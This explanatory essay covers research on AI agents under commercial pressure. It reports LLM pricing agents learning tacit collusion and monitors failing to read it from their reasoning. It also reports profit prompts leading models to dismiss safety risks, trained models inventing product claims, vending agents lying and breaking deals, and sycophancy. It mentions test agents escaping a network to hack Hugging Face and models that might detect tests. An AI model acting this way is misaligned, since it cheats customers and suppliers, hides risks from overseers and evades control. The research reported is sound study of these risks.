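However, Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from stations' behaviour, and nobody examined the algorithms. Fast reactions could raise prices even if the software learned nothing, because a station has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rival to match the cut within minutes. Either way, the study comes unusually close to comparing the same profit motive with and without the software.

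### Algorithms that taught themselves

An experiment by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that independent algorithms can learn to collude. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a simple method in which an algorithm keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price, given both sellers' prices in the last round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it used:

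new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round),

where α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit.

Pairs of these algorithms ended up charging well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. The algorithms learned this punishment without being programmed to do it, because prices that led a rival to cut its own were less profitable.

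Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, more than most shops could manage, and Fish and colleagues add that competitors could easily exploit such algorithms. The result also depends on the market and the method. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had settled near the competitive price. In one of the exceptions, two copies of an algorithm called UCB kept prices near the maximum.

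### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues replaced Q-learning with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and, given tools, carry out tasks. Each of two sellers used an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. In every round, each agent received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

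GPT-4 needed no training period, and prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. A shopkeeper could easily choose the first wording without intending to collude. Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

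To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against starting a price war. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Notes in favour of undercutting lowered them by about as much. Replacing the notes also erased whatever else the agent had written, but the opposite effects suggest that the content of the new notes mattered.

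The prospect of retaliation may have mattered more than retaliation itself. With the first set of instructions, a 10-cent price cut by one seller was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next round. If the first seller stayed 10 cents cheaper, the estimates imply that the other would eventually lower its price by about 2 cents. These responses are far milder than a return to full competition, although an average can hide a few harsh ones.

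Riemer and colleagues ran a similar test with a small DeepSeek model that reasons in writing before it answers. It started near the competitive price of 1.473 and received a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit. Over 300 rounds its price averaged 1.669, about 13 per cent above the competitive level. They measured collusion by how far profit had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

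profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The sellers averaged a profit of 27.36, compared with 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit gain was 5.06/11.45, or 0.44.

### Trying to stop it

| | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, told to maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.44 |
| Also told that the government monitors its behaviour and reasoning | 1.566 | 0.28 |
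| Fined by another AI agent | 1.641 | 0.39 |
| Also told to avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.19 |
| Internal activity adjusted towards competition | 1.494 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, told to maximise profit | 1.554 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4, also told to avoid collusion | 1.474 | 0.00 |

Telling the DeepSeek model to avoid collusion cut the profit gain by more than half but raised the average price almost to the monopoly level. The sellers were pricing badly, so customers paid more and the sellers earned less than before. Anyone who measured harm by the profit gain alone would have mistaken this for an improvement.

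Riemer and colleagues found no clear effect from the fines. They report that Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) had more success in a market where sellers choose quantities rather than prices, though profits there also stayed above the competitive level.

GPT-5.4's price fell to the competitive level when it was given the same instruction against collusion, which suggests that the smaller model failed partly because of its size. But the instruction helps only if sellers include it, and a profit-seeking seller has little reason to.

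To steer the DeepSeek model, meaning to adjust its internal activity, the researchers found 50 moments in earlier runs after which collusion tended to increase and 50 after which it tended to decrease. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two groups, then subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model was reasoning. Adding it instead raised the profit gain to 0.78.

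Another AI model read the reasoning and put the probability that the seller was colluding at 32 to 34 per cent at every setting, from nearly competitive to highly collusive. A panel of seven models did no better at telling the settings apart. An inspector who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed the change. But the researchers had created the mismatch by altering the model, and an unaltered model's reasoning may be more revealing. When an unaltered model was explicitly instructed to collude, the judging model's estimate rose from 34 to 42 per cent.

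### How easily the high prices collapse

Most of these experiments pair a model with a copy of itself. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a larger DeepSeek model. They called a seller patient if it was told to value future profit and short-sighted if it was told to maximise only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
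|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The effect of hiding one seller's past prices supports the reasoning behind the RealPage settlement, because a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't punish it. Q-learning seems to have disrupted collusion by changing prices erratically, whatever the language model did. A size difference between two language models barely mattered. The smaller model learned to follow the larger one, which kept its price steady.

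The same paper gives reasons not to rely on this fragility. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, and mismatched pairs still charged 36 to 42 per cent more. The 57 per cent increase may have earned the sellers little, however. The competitive price appears to be the same 1.473 that Riemer and colleagues used. If demand is the same too, two sellers who both charge 57 per cent more, or 2.31, would earn about 24 each, barely more than by competing, while customers would lose a great deal. An instruction to avoid collusion brought the GPT-5-mini pair's price down to 1.04, just above cost.

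How a company sets up the model can matter as much as which model it uses. In Bichler and colleagues' market with identical products, agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw summaries of past results and chose a mixture of prices once every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers combined different arrangements, one seller sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly charged slightly less, and both charged more than cost.

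Companies may also automate the writing of instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model read the results of earlier markets and revise the instructions that two sellers shared. After three revisions, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level, and the revised instructions also worked in new markets. But total profit did not change significantly, and the improvement in coordination was statistically significant only after the third revision. This is weak evidence that automated instructions raise prices, but better evidence that they can stabilize existing collusion.

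Simulated markets leave out new competitors, changing products and customers who complain. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as predictable seasons and rivals who face one another for years. The German study suggests that software can raise margins in a real market, but it does not cover language models, which companies have only recently begun to use for pricing.

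### High prices without an agreement

American law punishes rivals for agreeing to fix prices, but generally not for charging high ones. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The usual example is a petrol station that watches the one across the road and matches its price. A court could hardly order the owner to ignore a competitor's price, and banning high prices would require the court to decide what the right price was.

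The government had a legal case against RealPage because it could present the landlords' sharing of data with a common adviser as evidence of a joint scheme. Using the same software is not enough by itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who had sued several Las Vegas hotels for licensing the same pricing program. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court held that the licences alone did not restrain trade.

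Language models that set prices independently may leave no evidence of an agreement. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, and it said no. A merchant could rely on that answer in good faith and still charge a collusive price. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the Department of Justice, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning puts pressure on companies to understand their software, but it doesn't make tacit collusion illegal.

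Riemer and colleagues argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, and that this reason disappears when software makes it easy. They want AI agents to pass a test before setting prices in real markets. Inspectors would put each agent in private simulations with a variety of competitors and judge it by its prices and profits, not its stated intentions. This would hold software to a stricter standard than a human manager who does the same thing, but customers lose just as much either way, and inspectors can run software through thousands of simulated markets, which they can't do with a manager.

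A test could still miss the problem. An agent might detect the test and compete only while it lasts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their emissions during inspections. A company could also pass with one set-up and then use another, and Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that this could change the outcome completely. Riemer and colleagues would withdraw approval if a company changed the instructions or the model.

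Limiting what sellers know about one another would avoid some of these difficulties, since nobody would have to judge an algorithm's intentions. It works best for private data such as the terms of signed leases, which other tenants never see anyway. It works less well for posted prices, because the German data that lets a station's software track rivals' prices also lets drivers find the cheapest petrol.

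## Language models told to maximise profit or win customers

Companies also use language models for work where honesty matters more than in setting prices, such as reviewing safety reports, writing adverts and dealing with suppliers. A model might do this work badly because somebody told it to seek profit, because a developer trained it on sales, or because it competes with other agents. In a real company these causes usually occur together. Experimenters can partly separate them by running the same model thousands of times and changing one thing.

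### One added paragraph

Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested the effect of the instruction alone. He gave eight models the job of financial assistant at Meridian, an invented maker of cleaning products with about $85 million in annual revenue. In each trial the model read one document and reported to the finance chief and the board. Each of the three documents combined a worrying sign with reassurance from one of the company's own experts:

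- Workplace injuries and other safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. The safety coordinator noted that four was still below the number at which the board had to be told.
- One shift worked 20 per cent of the hours but had seven of the 12 near-misses. The plant's safety manager credited a supervisor who encouraged people to report them.
- A bathroom cleaner's average score for eye irritation fell exactly on the line for a stricter label. The manager in charge of labelling preferred the median, which was lower.

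In a third of the trials, the instructions did not mention the company's goal. In another third, a short paragraph made profitability the model's "primary objective" and warned it against both reporting routine matters and missing serious ones. In the rest, the instructions gave the same goal and spelled out the possible consequences of each kind of mistake. Each combination of three documents, three sets of instructions and eight models was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

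A panel of three language models judged the answers. With the short profit paragraph, the share of answers that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent, or about 167 fewer warnings in 1,200 trials. Spelling out the consequences of both mistakes helped only slightly. The share that dismissed the risk still rose by 5.4 points, and 66.0 per cent recommended telling the board.

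More than 99 per cent of the models' written reasoning mentioned the danger, with or without the profit goal. But the goal changed how the models used arguments about money. The share of reasoning that cited money as a reason to raise the alarm, for instance because an accident would cost more than an inquiry, fell from 56 to 46 per cent, while the share that cited it as a reason to dismiss the risk rose from 24 to 36 per cent. The missing warnings to the board are firmer evidence than these figures, because written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produces a model's answer, as the pricing experiments found.

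### Profit or any business goal

The main experiment changed two things at once, because the profit paragraph also told the model not to report routine matters. So's follow-up with four of the models removed that instruction and varied only the goal.

| Goal | Change in risk-dismissing answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | +9.7 |
| Growth | +9.7 |
| Profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
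| Profit and safety | +6.4 |
| The interests of all stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The reported significance levels imply a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so the differences among the first seven goals mean little. According to So, the direction of the goal matters, since every goal that serves profit makes the models more permissive and the safety goal does not. But "reasonable diligence" is hardly a profit goal, and "use sound business judgment" does not tell a manager to put money first. The results fit another explanation about equally well, that any reminder to think like a manager makes a model treat a borderline report as routine.

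So also argues that the models were not simply obeying orders, because an equally forceful safety goal should then have made them more cautious. But a safety goal may have had little to add, because the company's policies in every trial already required the model to inform the board of safety trends that suggested a wider risk. Those policies also make the profit result more worrying, since one short paragraph about profit weakened the effect of a written safety rule.

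The effect also varied widely between models. The profit paragraph raised risk-dismissing answers by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, by more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini and by 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Those three models account for nearly nine-tenths of the average effect. Answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed, so a different set of eight models could have produced a much larger or smaller average. In a small preliminary test, letting o4-mini reason for longer cut the effect from about 20 points to 3.

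Every model reported clear dangers, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, whatever goal it was given. The goal made a difference only in borderline cases, but great harm can result from those. In 1925 the danger from lead in the streets was a borderline case, and Kehoe offered expert reassurance about it.

Two people checked the panel's marking of 100 answers in the study, but nobody gave the documents to human managers with and without the profit paragraph for comparison. Managers might have responded just as strongly, as Tolstedt's team at Wells Fargo did when it treated warnings about sales goals as haggling. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a profit instruction can change a model's judgement, but it provides no evidence about whether replacing a manager with a model makes a company less safe.

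### Training on what customers choose

Training, unlike an instruction, changes the model itself, so it alters how the model behaves even when nobody mentions profit. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products. Another language model played twenty customers with different backgrounds, each of whom chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories.

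The customers saw the pitches but not the product's true description, so a model could win them over by inventing a feature. Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, one trained model advertised a sports watch case as soft silicone when the description did not mention silicone.

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The first two pairs mix results from different models or training methods. The table groups results by model, using the version that also learned from comments. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of contests against itself.

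| | Wins against untrained model | False content before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

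A percentage rise can look dramatic when the starting rate is low. The 189 per cent increase means that Qwen went from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to 49. That is a real change, but 95 per cent of its posts still passed the check. Llama's 14 per cent increase in misleading sales pitches amounts to about three more in 1,024. When the checking model graded the untrained Llama's pitches three times, its count of misleading ones varied between 18 and 26, so a difference of three could easily be noise. If the Llama figures are right, though, a company that writes a million pitches would produce about 3,200 more misleading ones.

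Llama's posts became both more popular and less false, so pursuing a commercial score does not always increase falsehood. The effect depends on what the audience likes. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims rose again, by an average of 18 per cent, but the average level of election disinformation did not change.

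El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people by showing volunteers pairs of pitches from Llama, one written before training and one after. The volunteers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. But the volunteers did not buy anything, so they could not discover that a claim was false and return the product.

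### Haggling over groceries

Training for profit also made models less honest in private negotiations. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller exchanged messages and offers over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Suppose the seller could get $1 for a bag of rice elsewhere and the buyer would otherwise pay $2. Any price in between benefits both, and $1.50 splits the gain equally.

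Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, nearly always reached a deal. In some trials, one side knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own. A judging model scored the informed side's honesty at between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means keeping quiet without lying. Many human negotiators would probably score no better. Despite its deception, the informed side got less of the gain. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious offer, and the informed side gave ground.

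The researchers then trained a small Qwen model, rewarding it for its share of the gain. In the rice example, their results would mean that a trained buyer lowers the price by about 45 cents and a trained seller raises it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training method. The trained seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by agreeing to it.

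Training the same model to play both roles led to fewer deals and cut the two sides' total gain from trade by up to 14 per cent of what was available. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the trained model's messages could stay as bland as before while its offers became much more aggressive. A company that monitored only the messages could miss this. The trials trained one small model with its written reasoning switched off, and the two sides never met again, so neither had a reputation to protect.

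### A simulated year of vending machines

Longer simulations let agents build up stock, debts and a history with one another. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The model has to order stock, set prices and deal with suppliers, some of them hostile, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. The score does not account for how the model treated its suppliers.

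In a competitive version, several agents work in the same place, share customers and can email one another. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 of these emails, from 13 models and 20 simulated years. One member of the team co-founded Andon Labs. The agents had instructions to run a profitable business but none about how to behave. A language model, backed by checks against the simulation's records, classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misconduct (false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats), including some from every simulated year.

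False statements of fact made up about 65 per cent of the misconduct, and attempts to coordinate prices about 21 per cent. Many of the false statements may have been mistakes. Summaries of the agent's reasoning were available for 218 flagged emails, and 33 of them confirmed an improper intention, mostly in cases of collusion. Summaries leave things out, so the true number could be higher. But the agents were at least careless. They made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records, and in 73 per cent of these cases the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day.

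Agents were more likely to engage in misconduct when replying to an agent that had recently done so. If at least one of the last five emails from that agent contained misconduct, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would turn a 12.6 per cent chance into about 19 per cent. Agents short of stock also behaved worse, though this result weakened when other models did the classifying. Falling revenue made no clear difference, and more capable models behaved no better or worse.

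These patterns suggest that agents pick up bad behaviour from one another, but Li and colleagues had no comparable emails from agents without rivals. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about competition, from a simulated online marketplace. Language models wrote product listings for competing merchants, and the researchers varied how many products the merchants had in common. The models rarely invented features when a merchant's products were distinctive, but did so much more often when rivals sold the same goods. A merchant whose product is identical to its rival's can stand out only by cutting the price or claiming something extra, and these merchants controlled only their listings, not their prices.

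In July 2026, Andon Labs reported a simulated vending contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Claude Opus 5 won after breaking 11 agreements and misleading suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the winner's average balance as $11,182, but Claude Opus 5 has the same score when it runs a business alone, so the figure may not come from the contest.

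Counting broken agreements is a poor way to measure harm to the public. An agent that breaks a price-fixing agreement cheats its rivals, but its customers pay less, while misleading suppliers has no such benefit.

### From simulated shops to real ones

The few reports from real businesses describe different failures. In an earlier project, Andon Labs had a Claude model run a vending machine at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, Claude's developer. At first it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts, which benefited its customers, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In 2026 Andon Labs gave another Claude agent, Luna, $100,000 and a San Francisco shop with two human employees. The founders say they want to find out where such agents fail, so Luna faces less pressure to make money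 than an ordinary shop manager would.

An agent in a simulation can't be sued or permanently lose a customer unless the researchers build that in. It may also have learned from its training data that bluffing is normal in a business game. Both would make simulated agents behave worse than deployed ones. On the other hand, a real company could train a model on sales for much longer than El and Zou did, and on customers' actual purchases.

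The models in So's study all date from 2025, and El and Zou's were small even then, but the far more capable Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still deceived others in the vending contest. The simulations are therefore good evidence that commercial goals can make current models behave dishonestly without anyone asking them to. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real companies. The gap between o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that an average is a poor guide to any one model, so a company that wants to know how its own model behaves would have to test it with the company's own instructions.

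### Making false claims cost sales

Telling the model to be honest, the simplest remedy, mostly failed in Yang and colleagues' marketplace. They tried six wordings with four models. When the instructions also pressed the merchant to win, between 43 and 93 per cent of the features that merchants added were false. Only a warning that lying would damage the merchant's reputation helped much, and it helped with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two open models.

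The researchers therefore designed a penalty that a marketplace could impose without knowing which claims were true. It relies on complaints, which are an unreliable guide because some deceived buyers say nothing and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. After each round, a merchant's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by

c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 0.075),

where c sets the overall severity. There is no penalty if the complaint rate is below 7.5 per cent. An honest merchant with 5 per cent mistaken complaints therefore loses nothing. If 27.5 per cent of buyers complain, a merchant with a perfect rating loses 4.6 × 0.20 × c = 0.92c, while one with a rating of 0.5 loses 0.56c. The penalty rises with the rating because buyers look less closely at sellers they trust, so each false claim by a trusted seller draws fewer complaints.

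Merchants with low ratings sold less, so their false claims misled fewer buyers. Honest merchants kept all their sales, whereas a flat penalty with no allowance for mistaken complaints reduced their sales by 9 per cent. But the rating penalty on its own barely changed what the merchants wrote. They invented far fewer features only when the researchers also followed a drop in rating with a note asking them to reconsider recent changes that might have caused it. The note did not mention honesty. When the merchants kept this lesson in memory, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

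A marketplace could not force merchants to use such a note, but merchants would have a reason to use it, since it protects their sales. The penalty resembles the charge on the polluting plant, but it is based on complaints instead of a regulator's estimate of the damage. Yang and colleagues found that it stops working when deceived buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. It would have done little about leaded petrol, because it relies on buyers to notice the harm and complain.

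Developers can also refuse to train a model for certain purposes. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on their election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its subject. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement.

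## AI companies under commercial pressure

OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to win users' approval before its system blocked the training of a model to win elections. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to its models. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened its main signal,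 which had been keeping flattery in check.

Some invented scores show how that could happen:

| | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if it counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher once user approval counts for more than 40 per cent of the score. Staff can cause this without wanting flattery, just by giving more weight to approval. That signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

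OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval offered little reassurance, because OpenAI had just trained the model to be liked. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

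OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. Its replies validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night staff changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company gave no estimate of the harm.

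This was a target-purpose gap, since OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged flattery. OpenAI acted within days, while Facebook spent years adjusting its ranking, probably because the flattery was so crude that users noticed and complained. The episode is weak evidence that the pursuit of money caused the flattery, because the details of the training come from OpenAI, which did not mention revenue. It is better evidence that a company can give more weight to popularity with users than to the doubts of its own experts.

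### Flattery that users like

People seem to like a milder kind of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that, when giving advice, 11 AI models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than humans did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum's readers had condemned the person asking, the models took that person's side 51 per cent of the time.

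In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. On a 7-point scale, those who talked to the flattering model ended up about 1 point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Part of the harm is an externality, because the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot, may miss out on an apology.

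Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, but they asked people about their intentions and did not observe whether anyone came back. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people briefly tried three assistants, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one rather than the neutral or challenging one. In a separate comparison, people who used a flattering assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

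Making an AI assistant more flattering may not attract more users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were less satisfied with a deliberately objective assistant than with the standard one (3.76 against 4.41), but versions with added flattery did no better than the standard. If this holds more widely, competition will penalise a company whose assistant is much blunter than its rivals', but it won't push flattery up without limit.

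Users are also poor judges of the damage. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on machine learning problems mostly failed to notice how flattery changed the answers they got. One participant ignored a correct diagnosis from the less flattering assistant, then rated that assistant unreliable. A thumbs-down from this person would have taught the model to give the wrong answer. Standard assistants can still do some good. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with one brought people of opposite leanings closer together, while a more flattering version had no clear effect.

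### A promise to pause

AI companies also warn of far larger harms, such as models that help people make biological weapons or that escape their developers' control. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one without that promise.

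Anthropic (2026) said its tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. Some safeguards also looked impossible for one company alone, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services.

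Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also gives competition as a reason. It describes a "collective action problem" in which, if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its influence. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, which it would then match. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. The promises therefore don't cover the most worrying case, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one of them is careless.

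This is the clearest evidence that competition affects how much risk a developer will accept, because Anthropic put it in writing. The argument has some merit. Hart and Zingales described a similar problem, in which a clean firm loses its customers to a dirty rival and so prevents no pollution. But every company in a race can make this argument about the others, including the company with the worst safeguards.

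The change also made Anthropic's other promises harder to rely on. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought the company had basically given up on hard commitments, but credited it with saying so openly before it had to break one.

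### Pauses and releases in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test network and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information about the test. Anthropic disclosed similar but less serious incidents of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents behaving this way could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

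OpenAI then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. The decision cost OpenAI sales, but selling customers an agent that ignores its limits would also have been a commercial risk.

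Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

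The companies' other actions fit less well with their warnings. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that, within a fortnight in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and raised $81.3 billion in its share sale. Google did not visibly slow down. It released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan.

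Anthropic's finances help explain why slowing down is hard. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus* reports that the company's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, twelve times the year before, but that it spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure and has committed to another $518 billion. A company with obligations that large needs its revenue to keep growing quickly. Anthropic's prospectus told investors that safety work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company has said that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July.

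That share, the training suspensions and the reasons for the November delay come from the companies' own statements. Outsiders can see when a model is released but can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start pretraining in November.

### Slowing down together or alone

A simple game shows how companies that would all like to slow down can end up racing. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. Their payoffs cover money and anything else they care about, and the last column gives the expected harm to everybody else. The numbers are invented.

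| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| A slows, B races | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| A races, B slows | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 | 20 |

Companies A and B each get 6 if both slow down and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced promise to slow down won't solve it.

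A charge of just over 2 on each company that races would remove the incentive to race, because slowing would then be more profitable whatever the other company did. Each decision to race adds at least 8 to the harm, so the charge need only be about a quarter of that harm.

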